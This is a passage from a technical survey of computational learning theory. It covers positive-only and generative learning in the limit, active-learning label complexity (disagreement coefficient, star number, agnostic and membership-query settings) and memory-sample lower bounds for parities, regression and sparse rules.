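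*Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra, 2026) shows that the same phenomenon occurs outside EMX, in ordinary labelling with only positive examples, a stricter relative of Valiant's original setting. Its class has VC dimension two and consists of the single points and the sets made of A plus one marker, where A is a fixed infinite set and there are infinitely many markers. After seeing two different points of A, a proper learner knows that the true rule contains A and one marker, but it may not know which. It must still output a marker, and a wrong one could have a large probability. A randomized learner can pick one of 20 markers at random, which keeps the expected error from a wrong marker to at most 5 percent. A deterministic learner must choose based on the sample alone. If A is extremely large, a theorem of Paul Erdős and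 Richard Rado guarantees an infinite part of A on which the learner always picks the same marker. An adversary can then draw the positive examples from that part and put a large probability on that marker when it is wrong. For one intermediate size of A, the axioms don't settle whether a deterministic learner exists.

### Generating valid strings

A learner that sees only positive examples has an easier task if it has to produce new members of the true set rather than identify the set. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan studied this task in 2024, using a model that goes back to E. Mark Gold's work on language learning in the 1960s. An unknown infinite set K of strings belongs to a known list L₁, L₂, …, and an adversary reveals the members of K one after another. Gold's learner must eventually name K, which is impossible for many lists. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that for every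 countable list a learner can, from some point on, always produce a new string that belongs to K. Their learner drops every set that lacks a revealed string. After t strings, it looks at the survivors among the first t sets and produces a new string from the last one that lies inside all earlier survivors. For example, if the list is the whole numbers, the even numbers and the multiples of 4, K is the even numbers, and 4, 8 and 12 have appeared, the learner picks the multiples of 4 and answers 16. It picked the wrong set, but 16 still belongs to K. Once K itself lies inside all earlier survivors, any later set the learner picks lies inside K, so its strings are valid.

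Jiaxun Li, Vinod Raman and Ambuj Tewari then asked when a fixed number of strings is enough, whatever K is, and this question does have a dimension that answers it. The dimension is the largest number of distinct strings for which the sets in the list that contain all of them share only finitely many members. A fixed number of strings is enough exactly when this dimension is finite, as it is for every finite list. Alkis Kalavasis, Anay Mehrotra and Grigoris Velegkas showed, also in 2024, that generators in a broad family can cover all of K while avoiding invalid strings only for lists on which Gold's learner could have named K.

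## Active learning: choosing which examples to label

Labels often take much more work to get than instances. A program can quickly collect millions of web pages, but a person has to read each one to say what it is about. *Active learning* is the study of learners that see unlabelled instances freely and choose which labels to request. The *label complexity* of a class is the smallest number of requests that is enough for error α with probability 1 − β, whatever the true rule and the distribution D. The learners of the earlier sections, which get the labels of random examples, are *passive*.

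There are two main versions of the model. In the *pool* version, the learner has a large supply of random instances from D and may request labels only for those, choosing each one based on earlier answers. With *membership queries*, it may ask about any instance it can construct, as Valiant's learner could in 1984. Most of the theory concerns pools because people can find constructed instances hard to label. A computer-generated image, for example, may show nothing recognisable. Researchers usually count only the labels requested and let the pool be arbitrarily large, as in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014).

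### Binary search and the empty interval

To learn a threshold with α = 0.001 and β = 0.05, a passive learner needs (1/α)ln(1/β) examples, which is 2,996. An active learner can draw 2,996 unlabelled instances and sort them. Their labels must be a run of 0s followed by a run of 1s, so there are 2,997 possibilities, and requesting the label of the middle instance eliminates about half of them. Repeating this determines all 2,996 labels in at most twelve requests. The learner then outputs what the passive learner would have, with the same guarantee. If it knows that D is uniform between 0 and 1, ten requests are enough, because each one halves the interval that contains the cut-off, and after ten its length is 1/1,024, which is less than α.

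Binary search is close to the best possible method for learning a threshold. *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (2014) uses a bound that Kulkarni, Mitter and Tsitsiklis proved in 1993. Suppose that a class contains M rules, any two of which disagree with probability more than 2α. One output can be within α of at most one of these rules, and k yes-or-no answers can lead to at most 2^k outputs, so the learner needs at least log₂((1 − β)M) answers to succeed with probability 1 − β. Under the uniform distribution there are 500 thresholds that far apart at α = 0.001, so the learner needs at least nine labels.

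The same bound shows that choosing which examples to label hardly helps with learning parities. On uniform inputs, any two different parities disagree on half of them, so every active learner needs at least n labels when α is below 1/4. A passive learner needs only about n + 5.

Active learning can help much less with intervals than with thresholds. Suppose that D is uniform on 999 points of a line. The class contains the empty interval, which labels everything 0, and, for each point, an interval containing only that point. Each point has probability slightly above 0.001, so at α = 0.001 the learner must get every label right. If the true interval is empty, every answer is 0, and the learner must output "empty" at least 95 percent of the time. It will therefore usually also output "empty" when the only 1 is at a point it has not asked about. To find that 1 with probability 0.95, it has to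 ask about at least 949 of the 999 points. A passive learner needs about 3,000 examples, so active learning saves only the labels that random sampling uses on repeated points. In general, the number of labels needed is of order 1/α. Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman note in *The True Sample Complexity of Active Learning* that simple cases like this one led some researchers to conclude that active learning does not help with most problems.

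The VC dimension can't explain the difference, since it is 1 both for this class and for thresholds.

### Asking only where the rules disagree

Binary search depends on the order of the line. In 1994 David Cohn, Les Atlas and Richard Ladner proposed a method that works for any class:

1. Take the next instance from the pool.
2. Check whether the rules that fit all the labels so far disagree about this instance.
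3. If they disagree, request its label and discard the rules that got it wrong.
4. If they all agree, record the label they agree on, at no cost.
5. After m instances, output any surviving rule.

Every recorded label is correct because the true rule always remains a candidate. The output therefore fits m random examples, so the ordinary bounds for passive learning apply, even though the learner requested only some of the labels.

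Suppose the true threshold is 0.37 and the pool begins 0.62, 0.80, 0.21, 0.45, 0.15. The learner requests the label of 0.62, which is 1, and infers that 0.80 also has label 1. It requests the labels of 0.21 and 0.45, which are 0 and 1, and infers that 0.15 has label 0. It requests the label of the i-th instance only if that instance is closer to the threshold than every earlier instance on the same side. At most two of the first i instances are the closest on their side, and each of the i is equally likely to have come last, so the chance of a request is at most 2/i. Adding this up over 2,996 instances gives about 16 labels on average, four more than binary search.

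For other classes, the number of labels saved depends on how quickly the disagreement region of the surviving rules shrinks as those rules improve. The *disagreement region* of a set of rules consists of the instances on which at least two of them disagree. For a true rule f and a positive number r, the rules that disagree with f with probability at most r have their own disagreement region. The *disagreement coefficient*, θ, is the largest value, over all r, of that region's probability divided by r.

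For thresholds, the rules within r of the truth have cut-offs at most r to either side, so their disagreement region has probability at most 2r and θ = 2. For an interval of width w under the uniform distribution, each end can move by r in either direction, which gives a ratio of 4 as long as r is below w. Once r reaches w, the rules within r include the empty interval and tiny intervals everywhere, so the disagreement region is the whole line and the ratio is 1/w. If the true interval is empty, the disagreement region is the whole line at every r, so θ is infinite.

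*Rates of convergence in active learning* (2011) derives the saving as follows. Let Δ be the probability of the current disagreement region. All requests fall inside this region, and after a batch of order θd of them, up to logarithmic factors, every surviving rule is wrong on at most a fraction 1/(2θ) of it. Survivors make no errors outside the region, so their total error is at most Δ/(2θ). By the definition of θ, rules this close to the truth disagree only on a region of probability at most θ × Δ/(2θ) = Δ/2. Each batch therefore halves the region. Once Δ is below α, every survivor is good enough, and this takes log₂(1/α) batches. The number of labels is of order

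θ·d·log(1/α),

up to further logarithmic factors. The passive learner's 1/α has become log(1/α), at the price of the factor θ.

Methods that skip the labels they can infer but do not rank the remaining examples are known as "mellow" (Hanneke, 2011, *Activized Learning*), and they can waste label requests. Price and Zhou (2023), in *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning*, describe a class in which the labels identify the rule in two ways. With 1,024 rules, each rule assigns the label 1 to a different one of 1,024 instances and 0 to the rest. The labels of ten more instances give the rule's number in binary, so those ten are enough to identify it. But the rules disagree on every instance, so the mellow method samples more or less at random, and only about one request in 103 goes to one of the ten.

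A greedy learner requests the label on which the remaining candidate rules are most evenly split. In 2004 Sanjoy Dasgupta showed that if some strategy can identify the true rule in a finite class H with k labels, the greedy one needs at most order k·log|H|. Price and Zhou prove that improving on this guarantee by more than a constant factor is NP-hard.

### The star number

Hanneke and Yang's *star number*, s, depends only on the class, unlike the disagreement coefficient, which also depends on the true rule and the distribution. A set of points is a *star* if the class contains a central rule and, for each point in the set, another rule that disagrees with the central rule at that point and agrees with it at all the others. The star number is the size of the largest star, or infinity if there is no largest. Every shattered set is a star, because a star requires only that each label can be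 changed on its own, so s is at least the VC dimension and may be far larger.

- Thresholds have s = 2. Only the nearest point on each side of the cut-off can change its label alone.
- Parities on n bits have s = n.
- Conjunctions on n bits have s = 2ⁿ, because for each string some conjunction labels that string 1 and all others 0.
- Intervals have infinite s, with the empty interval as the central rule.
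- Halfspaces in the plane also have infinite s, because a straight line can cut off any one of a set of points on a circle.

The star number s limits the average number of labels requested by the method of Cohn, Atlas and Ladner under every distribution. The learner requests the i-th label only if some rule agrees with the truth on the first i − 1 instances and disagrees on the i-th. Among any i instances, at most s would trigger a request if placed last, because such instances form a star around the true rule. Each instance is equally likely to come last, so the chance of a request is at most s/i. Summing over m > s instances gives an average of at most s(1 + ln(m/s)) labels, so the number of labels grows at most logarithmically with the sample size.

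If s is infinite, the argument about the empty interval applies to any class. For every α there is a star of about 1/α points, and if D is uniform on them, the learner has to ask about nearly all of them to rule out a change at a single point. By Hanneke and Yang's theorem, the worst-case label complexity of an infinite class is therefore of order log(1/α) if the star number is finite, and at least of order 1/α if it is infinite. A finite star number helps only when 1/α is larger than s. For conjunctions on 10 bits, s is 1,024, and at α = 0.001 the learner still needs about 950 labels under the worst distribution.

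Hanneke and Yang also showed that the disagreement coefficient's largest value, over all distributions and true rules, equals the star number. The same holds for nearly all the other measures proposed for active learning. Most natural classes have an infinite star number, so exponential savings usually require a favourable distribution. For instance, halfplanes whose boundary passes through the origin have θ = 2 if D is uniform over directions, because a line with error at most r can differ from the true one by only a small angle.

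### When some labels are wrong

All these methods discard a rule as soon as one label contradicts it. If the true threshold is 0.7 and the label at 0.5 is wrongly reported as 1, binary search makes all its remaining requests to the left of 0.5 and ends with an error of at least 0.2. Active learners are especially vulnerable to wrong labels because they request labels near the boundary, where labels tend to be least reliable.

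*Agnostic Active Learning* (Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford, 2006) gave the first active learner that works with arbitrary noise. The algorithm, A², keeps a set of surviving rules and requests labels only in their disagreement region. It labels a random batch from the region and computes lower and upper limits that very probably enclose each survivor's error rate there. It discards a rule only if the rule's lower limit is above another rule's upper limit. The batch grows until the region has lost half its probability, and then a new round begins on the smaller region. All the survivors make the same errors outside the region, so the best rule in the class also has the lowest error rate inside it and very probably survives. The algorithm stops when the remaining uncertainty about the errors, multiplied by the probability of the region, is at most α.

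The method needs few labels because the difference between two rules' error rates within the region is multiplied by the region's probability. In a region of probability 0.01, a difference of 0.1 changes the total error by only 0.001. For thresholds, suppose that the error of the best rule, *opt*, is below α/16. Until the region's probability Δ falls below α, the best rule is wrong on less than 1/16 of the region, while a threshold more than a quarter of the region away from the best one is wrong on more than 3/16. A fixed number of labels is enough to detect this gap of 1/8, whatever the size of the region. Once such thresholds are discarded, the remaining ones disagree only within a quarter of the region on either side of the best cut-off, so the region has halved. The total number of labels is of order log(1/α), up to smaller factors, as without noise. Because A² only compares rules, it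 can find a nearly best rule with fewer labels than it would need to estimate that rule's own error.

Price and Zhou adapt the greedy approach to noisy labels, assuming the learner knows D. Their algorithm reduces a rule's weight after each wrong prediction instead of discarding the rule, and spreads its label requests over many informative instances so that an adversary can't corrupt all their labels. If α is at least a constant times opt, the algorithm needs at most about log|H| times as many labels as the best possible algorithm.

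If α is much smaller than opt, exponential savings are impossible. Suppose that one instance has probability 0.2 and its label is a coin toss that lands 1 with probability either 0.525 or 0.475, while the learner knows all other labels. The best rule has error 0.2 × 0.475 = 0.095, and choosing the wrong label for this instance adds 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. To keep the added error below 0.01, the learner has to determine which probability is correct, which takes about 1,080 labels for 95 percent confidence. With d such instances, it has to do this for most of them. In general the number of labels is at least of order d·opt²/α², a lower bound that Matti Kääriäinen found in 2006 and Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford later refined.

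In the same example, a passive learner receives the doubtful instance only once in every five examples, so it needs about 5,400 labels. An active learner can request that instance's label every time, so it still needs only a fifth as many, a fraction that is about twice opt.

For a long time nobody knew whether every class allows this saving. Passive learning needs on the order of d·opt/α² labels when α is small. According to *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning* (2025), the best general bound for active learning was of order θ·d·(log(1/α) + opt²/α²), where θ is computed only over scales r above opt + α. For intervals, θ can be as large as 1/(opt + α). With d = 2, opt = 0.1 and α = 0.01, and ignoring constants and logarithms, passive learning needs 2,000 labels. The opt²/α² part of the active bound is 200 labels before multiplying by θ, but θ can be about 9,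 which raises it to 1,800, nearly as many as passive learning needs.

Hanneke and Yang had found a sign that θ might not be necessary. Under *Tsybakov noise*, where labels may be close to fair coin tosses but only on rare instances, they proved that active learning beats passive learning for every class of finite VC dimension. If there is enough of this noise, classes of the same VC dimension need about the same number of labels, however large their star numbers. Then Hanneke (2025), in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning*, settled the general question. The leading term of the optimal label complexity is of order

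opt²·(d + log(1/β))/α²

for every class, which is smaller than the passive cost by a factor proportional to opt. In the interval example the leading term is 200 labels. The other terms grow no faster than about d/α, so they matter less and less as α shrinks. They can't disappear, because with opt = 0 the leading term is zero and a possibly empty interval still costs order 1/α.

The factor θ drops out when rules are compared in pairs. If two rules f and g both have error close to opt, they differ with probability at most about 2·opt, because one of them is wrong wherever they differ. Labels from the region where they differ are enough to compare them. Other pairs may differ elsewhere. A² samples from all these regions together, and their total probability can be θ times as large, so most of its labels don't help compare any particular pair.

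The newer strategy treats the noisy places separately. *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) describes a version for passive learning. The learner looks for two nearly optimal rules with almost equal errors that disagree on a comparatively large region. It moves that region into an isolated set and repeats the search on the rest, while gradually discarding the worse rules.

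The isolated set has probability at most about 2·opt. On a region of probability p where f and g differ, each example is an error for exactly one of them, and since their errors are nearly equal, each is wrong on about half of the region. Removing it therefore lowers f's error on the remaining instances by about p/2. The lowest error of any rule on the remaining instances starts at opt and cannot fall below zero, which limits the total probability removed to about 2·opt. Inside the isolated set, the learner requests labels densely, which takes on the order of d·opt²/α² labels. Outside it, two rules that differ a lot also have clearly different errors, so few labels are enough to separate them, much as with clean data. The coefficient θ is no longer needed, because the learner does not spread its dense sampling over the whole disagreement region. Hanneke, Wang and Xu used the same idea to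 remove a logarithmic factor from the passive bound for Tsybakov noise, a problem that had been open for twenty years.

### Success without a certificate

Intervals require 1/α labels partly because the definition of success requires a single number of labels that works for every interval. Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman instead fix the target rule and study how the learner's error changes as the number of labels grows. Their learner for intervals requests labels of random pool instances until it finds a 1, then runs a binary search on each side of that instance. If it never finds a 1, it outputs the empty interval.

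Suppose that D is uniform between 0 and 1, the true interval has width 0.1 and α = 0.001. With 95 percent probability, the first phase takes at most 29 labels. The two binary searches then need 11 labels each to locate the endpoints to within 0.0005, for a total of at most 51. A passive learner that outputs the smallest interval consistent with its data needs about 4,700 labelled examples. If the true interval is empty, the active learner's hypothesis is already correct before it requests any labels.

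For an interval of width w, the first phase takes about 3/w labels, however small α is. The earlier lower bound still holds because it uses a different interval, just wider than α, for each α. After 500 labels that are all 0, the learner can't tell whether it already has the right answer or has missed an interval of width 0.002. To *verify* that its error is below α, it still needs order 1/α labels.

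Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman prove that, for every class of finite VC dimension and every distribution, any passive learner has an active counterpart that needs a vanishing fraction of the passive learner's labels as the allowed error α shrinks to zero. The only exceptions are true rules that the passive learner can identify exactly from a bounded number of examples. For each fixed rule, the number of labels therefore grows more slowly than 1/α. Their active learner must be designed for a particular distribution, but Hanneke removed this restriction with a general procedure that turns any passive learner into a better active one.

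In *Universal Rates for Active Learning* (2024), Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues fixed the distribution and the true rule, and determined all the possible rates at which the error can fall with the number of labels m. The constants in these rates may depend on both the distribution and the rule. The learner must decide in advance how many unlabelled instances it will look at, but it may choose as many as it likes.

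| Example of a class | Error with m random labels | Error with m chosen labels |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on the whole numbers | e^(−m) | As fast as we like |
| Intervals on the real line | 1/m | e^(−m) |
| Halfspaces in the plane | 1/m | Faster than 1/m, but by as little as we like |
| All rules on an infinite set | As slow as we like | As slow as we like |

Each row corresponds to a kind of infinite tree that the class does or does not contain. The *star tree* separates intervals from halfspaces. Each of its nodes is a star with one more point than the node before, and each branch changes the label of one of those points. The class must contain a rule for every path. Intervals have no infinite star tree, because once one point has label 1, the learner only has to find the two ends, which is a pair of threshold problems with star number 4. Halfspaces never become simpler in this way, and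 active learning is certain to improve on passive learning for them, though the gain may be very slight.

### Invented questions

The star number no longer determines how many labels a learner needs if the learner can query points it constructs itself. Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, compare two classes with infinite star number. For intervals, constructed queries do not help, because any one of many points could be the only one labelled 1, and querying the gaps between the points does not help to find it. For halfspaces in the plane, constructed queries reduce the worst-case number of labels from order 1/α to order log(1/α).

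Suppose the 999 points of the interval example lie around a circle of radius 1, and the true halfplane contains one of them or none. A learner that can ask only about these points still needs about 950 labels. A learner that can invent questions can also ask about points on a concentric circle of radius 10. If the boundary line crosses the small circle, it divides the large one into two nearly equal arcs, one labelled 0 and the other 1. At most four questions find two opposite points with different labels. A binary search along each half-circle between them finds where the line crosses, and the two crossings determine the line. About 54 questions in all locate it to within roughly a millionth, which is enough unless the line almost touches one of the 999 points. In 2020 Max Hopkins and colleagues gave a method without that exception. It finds all the labels of any N points in n dimensions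 with order n log² n · log N invented questions.

Nobody has yet characterised the classes that can be learned with few questions when the learner may make up the examples it asks about. Wang and Dughmi show that the most natural extension of the pool theory fails. They conjecture that whether a class can be learned this way depends on whether some question can always eliminate a fixed share of the remaining possibilities.

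A large enough pool can sometimes replace invented questions. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (Sharma, 2026) studies halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin. These label a point by its direction alone, so the learner can replace an invented point with a pool point in almost the same direction, and the label is the same unless the boundary passes between the two. If every flat surface through the origin has probability zero, and every patch of directions together with the opposite patch has positive probability, then order n log³ n · log(n/(αβ)) labels are enough, and this number does not otherwise depend on the distribution. If either condition fails, there are distributions for which a pool learner needs order 1/α labels, while log(1/α) invented questions are enough.

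Sharma's method, however, needs a pool of unlabelled data whose size is exponential in n, even when the directions are uniform. In three or more dimensions, whatever pool size is fixed in advance, the learner must still request order 1/α labels for some distribution that meets both conditions.

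## Learning with limited memory

Every learner so far could store its whole sample and reread any example. In the *streaming* model, examples arrive one at a time, and the learner cannot return to one after reading it. It carries only b bits of memory from one example to the next, so it is always in one of 2^b *memory states*. The current state and the new example determine the next state, and the final state determines the output. Computing time is unlimited, and the b bits do not include the current example or a clock that counts examples. Lower bounds in this model therefore depend only on information and, like those for statistical queries, rest on no unproved assumption.

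Some classes can be learned with very little memory. The threshold learner keeps one number, the smallest instance with label 1. The conjunction learner keeps one bit for each of the 2n literals, or 2,000 bits when n = 1,000, which is about the size of two examples. Learning parities on uniform inputs takes far more memory unless the learner sees exponentially many examples.

### Parities: memory or examples

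Let n = 1,000. A learner that stores 1,005 examples and then runs Gaussian elimination needs about a million bits. It can use about a quarter as many by solving as the examples arrive. After j useful examples, it has written s₁, …, s_j in terms of the other n − j unknown bits, which takes j(n − j + 1) bits. It substitutes these expressions into each new example. Half the time s_(j+1) still appears in the result, and the learner solves for it. Otherwise it discards the example.

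At the other extreme, the learner stores a single candidate and checks it against fresh examples. A wrong candidate fits each example with probability 1/2, so the learner usually rejects it after a few examples and moves on to the next. It needs memory only for the candidate and a short counter of consecutive successes, but it has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates to go through.

A compromise is to keep just the examples whose last 250 bits are all 0, which are only one in 2²⁵⁰. These form a parity problem on 750 bits, and once the learner has solved that, it can easily work out which of the last 250 bits the parity includes.

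| Method for n = 1,000 | Bits of memory | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Store everything, then solve | 1,000,000 | 1,005 |
| Solve while reading | 250,000 | 2,000 |
| Use only examples that end in 250 zeros | 140,000 | 10⁷⁸ |
| Try candidates one by one | 1,010 | 10³⁰¹ |

In 2015 Jacob Steinhardt, Gregory Valiant (not the Valiant of the 1984 model) and Stefan Wager conjectured that nothing much better is possible, because a learner needs at least n²/4 bits of memory or at least 2^(n/4) examples. At the time, nobody had proved a non-trivial lower bound on the number of examples for any learning problem, even for learners whose memory holds no more than one example. Raz (2016), in *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory*, proved the conjecture with smaller constants and pointed out that the original ones were too ambitious, because the third method in the table uses only 9n²/64 bits.

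Raz proved that a learner with fewer than n²/25 bits of memory needs exponentially many examples to find a hidden parity on n bits. For n = 1,000 the limit is 40,000 bits, or five kilobytes. More generally, for any c below 1/20 there is a positive γ such that a learner with cn² bits of memory and 2^(γn) examples finds the parity with probability at most of order 2^(−γn).

The size of γ depends on how far the memory is below the limit. *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (2023), a survey, gives the number of examples as 2^(n/25), which is about 10¹² for n = 1,000. The constants in Raz's own proof support a smaller number at n²/25 bits. For n = 1,000, they rule out learners with 40,000 bits and up to about 80,000 examples, and learners with 10,000 bits and up to nearly 10²⁰ examples. The growth with n is certainly exponential, but the theorem does not cover memory between its limit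 of 50,000 bits and the 250,000 bits that the practical method uses.

Exponential lower bounds are rare in the study of computing with little memory. In the usual setting a program can reread its input any number of times, and for many problems researchers can't prove that the running time must grow much faster than the input's length. A streaming learner, by contrast, can't go back to an example it hasn't stored, though it can get a new one that is just as good.

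Raz also used the theorem to build a cipher. Alice and Bob share a secret string of n bits. For each bit of a message they take a fresh random string, which anyone may see, and compute the parity of its bits at the positions where the secret has a 1. Alice flips the message bit if the parity is 1, and Bob undoes the flip. To learn the secret, an eavesdropper has to solve the parity problem, so the cipher is safe against anyone with fewer than n²/25 bits of memory, for up to exponentially many uses. Protecting against an eavesdropper with a terabyte of memory takes a secret of about 14 million bits, or 1.8 megabytes.

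### Why small memories fail

The proof represents the learner as a layered graph. Layer t has one node for each possible memory state after t examples, so it has at most 2^b nodes. Each node has one arrow into the next layer for each example that might arrive. A run of the learner is a path through this graph.

Suppose the hidden string s is uniformly random. Each node then has a *posterior*, the probability of each of the 2ⁿ strings given that the path passes through that node. The best output at a node is its most probable string, so the learner is likely to succeed only if it reaches a node whose posterior is concentrated on a few strings.

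A node loses information because different histories can lead to it. With n = 3, suppose that a node is equally likely to follow the equation s₁ + s₂ = 1 or the equation s₂ + s₃ = 0. Each equation has four solutions, and two strings, 100 and 011, satisfy both. Those two have probability 1/4 each, and the four strings that satisfy only one equation have probability 1/8 each. Two independent draws from this posterior coincide with probability 3/16. That probability is 1/8 at the start and 1/4 after one known equation, so this node holds less information than a single equation.

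Suppose first that the learner's memory is always an exact list of equations, and that n = 1,000. Fix one node that stores 200 particular independent equations. On the way to it, the learner knows at most 200 equations. A new example brings the learner closer to the node only if the instance is a sum of one string from the span of the learner's equations and one from the span of the node's. There are at most 2⁴⁰⁰ such sums among 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings, so the chance is at most 2⁻⁶⁰⁰. This has to happen 200 times, and the bound halves each time because the two spans overlap more. The product of these bounds is 2⁻¹³⁹⁹⁰⁰. Allowing for the different moments at which the progress could occur raises it by a comparatively small factor. If the graph has fewer than about 2¹³⁹⁰⁰⁰ nodes, the learner will almost certainly never reach a node that stores 200 independent equations.

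Other learners may merge histories in any way. Raz splits each of their nodes into several, so that the posterior at each new node is close to uniform over the solutions of some list of equations. For n = 1,000, the splitting multiplies the number of nodes that matter by about 2⁹⁰⁰⁰⁰. The argument therefore still works if the learner has fewer than about 2⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ states, which gives the limit of n²/20 bits.

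Later proofs avoid the splitting. *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* (Lyu, Tal and colleagues, 2023) summarises the newer argument, which for n = 1,000 runs roughly as follows.

1. Take a node t at which two draws from the posterior coincide with probability at least 2⁻⁸⁰⁰, compared with 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ at the start. The *similarity* between the learner's current node and t is the probability that a draw from one posterior equals a draw from the other. It begins at 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so on the way to t it has to grow by a factor of 2²⁰⁰.
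2. An example removes all strings that contradict its label, and the learner rescales the rest. If the instance splits the current posterior into equal halves, and also splits its overlap with t into equal halves, the similarity stays the same.
3. Nearly every instance does this. By the same use of Pythagoras's theorem that defeats statistical queries, the squared imbalances of the splits, added up over all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ instances, equal 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times the probability that two draws coincide. At a node that knows less than t, the total is below 2²⁰⁰. Fewer than 2⁴⁰⁰ instances can therefore have an imbalance above 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so a random one does with probability below 2⁻⁶⁰⁰. A similar bound holds for the overlap.
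4. An uneven split of the overlap at most doubles the similarity, so the learner needs about 200 of these accidents to reach t. In general, the probability of that shrinks like 2^(−cn²) for some constant c. If there are fewer nodes than this allows, the learner has a negligible chance of reaching any node that knows so much.
5. An uneven split of the posterior itself could raise the similarity enormously in one go. But whether this happens doesn't depend on t, so the proof can simply concede those runs to the learner. Each example causes one with exponentially small probability, and exponentially many examples are needed before it matters.

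### Which classes need a large memory

Only step 3 of the newer proof uses a property specific to parities. Garg, Raz and Tal (2017), in *Extractor-Based Time-Space Lower Bounds for Learning*, replace that property with a general condition. The condition treats the class as a table with a row for each instance, a column for each rule and the labels as entries. It requires every block formed from at least a fraction 2^(−k) of the rows and a fraction 2^(−ℓ) of the columns to contain nearly as many 0s as 1s, with a difference of at most a fraction 2^(−r) of the block. Such a table is called a *two-source extractor*, because a row and a column drawn from two imperfect random sources still yield a nearly fair bit. Any learner for such a class needs order k·ℓ bits of memory or 2^(Ω(r)) examples, where Ω(r) stands for at least a constant times r. This holds even if the learner only has to predict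 labels slightly better than a coin toss.

For parities, all three parameters are proportional to n, which gives Raz's bound again. Thresholds fail the condition badly because the block formed by points in the top quarter of the line and cut-offs in the bottom quarter contains only 1s. This is consistent with a threshold learner needing to remember only one number.

Having separate parameters k and ℓ matters when rules are much longer than examples. A quadratic polynomial over 100 bits, with arithmetic modulo 2, has 5,051 coefficients, so learning it requires about that many examples, which take about half a million bits to store. Earlier theorems gave a memory bound of the order of the square of the shorter length, here 100², or 10,000 bits. The bound of Garg and colleagues is of order 5,051 × 50, or about 250,000 bits, which is within a constant factor of the memory needed to store the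 sample.

The condition also holds for almost every table of random labels, and for any class in which each pair of rules agrees on close to half of all instances. The second property also makes a class hard to learn from statistical queries. Learning a parity whose hidden subset has only h positions requires either order n·h bits of memory or 2^(Ω(h)) examples. Small decision trees and ORs of a few ANDs can compute such parities, so similar bounds apply to them.

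### Several passes and noisy labels

A learner that may read the same stream twice is harder to analyse, because what it stores during the first pass can make the examples in the second partly predictable, so they no longer behave like fresh random strings. In 2019 Garg, Raz and Tal proved that a two-pass learner needs either order n^1.5 bits of memory or 2^(Ω(√n)) examples. Lyu and colleagues raised this to the full n² bits or 2^(Ω(n)) examples, and extended it to any constant number of passes.

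For q passes, their lower bound is n²/c_q bits, where c_q = C·100^(3^q) for some constant C. At three passes c_q is 10⁵⁴ times C, so the bound exceeds the length of one example only once n reaches about that size. For larger q, Lyu and colleagues give an algorithm that uses order n²/log q bits and order qn examples, so any number of passes that grows with n brings the memory below order n². With about n^(log n) passes, order n bits are enough. For a fixed number of passes the two bounds differ only by a constant factor, but that factor grows very quickly with q.

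When labels are flipped at random with rate η, identifying the parity takes order n/λ² examples, where λ = 1 − 2η, and storing them takes order n²/λ² bits. *Memory-Sample Lower Bounds for Learning Parity with Noise* (2021) proves that a learner needs order n²/λ bits or exponentially many examples. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs in Tensor PCA and Related Problems via Communication Complexity* (2022) reports a conjecture that the correct memory bound is n²/λ². The gap between the two bounds is a factor of 1/λ, which is 2 at η = 0.25 and 50 at η = 0.49.

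### Linear regression

Over the real numbers, a learner can approach the answer gradually. In linear regression, the learner must find an unknown vector x of k numbers, here with Euclidean length 1. Each instance is a vector a of k independent draws from the standard normal distribution, and its label is the inner product of a and x, plus a little noise. If the noise is tiny, Gaussian elimination finds x from k examples but has to store on the order of k² numbers.

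Kaczmarz's method stores only its current guess, which is k numbers. For each example it moves the guess the shortest distance that makes it fit that example. Suppose x is (3, 1), ignoring the restriction on its length, and the guess starts at (0, 0). The instance (1, 1) has label 4 and moves the guess to (2, 2). The instance (1, 0) has label 3 and moves it to (3, 2). The instance (1, 2) has label 5 and moves it to (2.6, 1.2). The distance from x falls from 3.2 to 1.4, then 1, then 0.45. On average each example multiplies the squared distance by 1 − 1/k, so reaching an error of α takes about 2k·ln(1/α) examples. For k = 1,000 and α = 10⁻⁶ that is 27,600 examples, compared with 1,000 for elimination. Squaring the memory therefore reduces the number of examples by a factor of 28 here, but by an exponential factor for parities.

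In 2019 Vatsal Sharan, Aaron Sidford and Gregory Valiant proved that a learner with at most k²/4 bits of memory needs order k·log log(1/α) examples, for small enough α and with label noise of at most 2^(−k/5). So having fewer than quadratically many bits does increase the number of examples needed, but log log(1/α) grows very slowly and is only 2.6 at α = 10⁻⁶ with natural logarithms. This lower bound has a factor of log log(1/α) where Kaczmarz's method has log(1/α). Wu, Wang and Deng (2026), in *The Cost of Working Memory in Streaming Mean Estimation*, cite an OpenAI manuscript of 27 September 2026, *Subsphere methods for memory–sample lower bounds in noiseless Gaussian regression*, which treats the case where the labels are exact.

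### Rules that are short but hard to find

Many rules used in practice depend on only a few features out of a large number. Brown, Bun and Smith (2022), in *Strong Memory Lower Bounds for Learning Natural Models*, show that learning such rules can take far more memory than storing them. The theorems for parities don't apply to these classes, because they fail the extractor condition.

Their basic problem involves, for example, k = 100 groups of people and records that each consist of a group number and n = 1,000,000 yes-or-no entries, such as genetic markers. In about half of the groups, one entry is the same for everybody. All other entries are coin tosses. After reading m records, the learner has to tell genuine records from random ones.

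Forty records from each group are plenty, since a random entry stays constant that long with probability 2⁻³⁹. The final answer names at most one entry and its value for each group, which takes about 2,100 bits. But when the first record of a group arrives, any of its million entries could be the important one. Keeping the first record of every group takes 100 million bits. The learner can use less memory if it watches a limited number of entries at a time and replaces those that turn out to vary. Its memory is then of order

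nk²/m bits,

or 2.5 million at 4,000 records and 25,000 at 400,000, ignoring constants. Brown and colleagues prove that no learner can do better by more than a constant factor.

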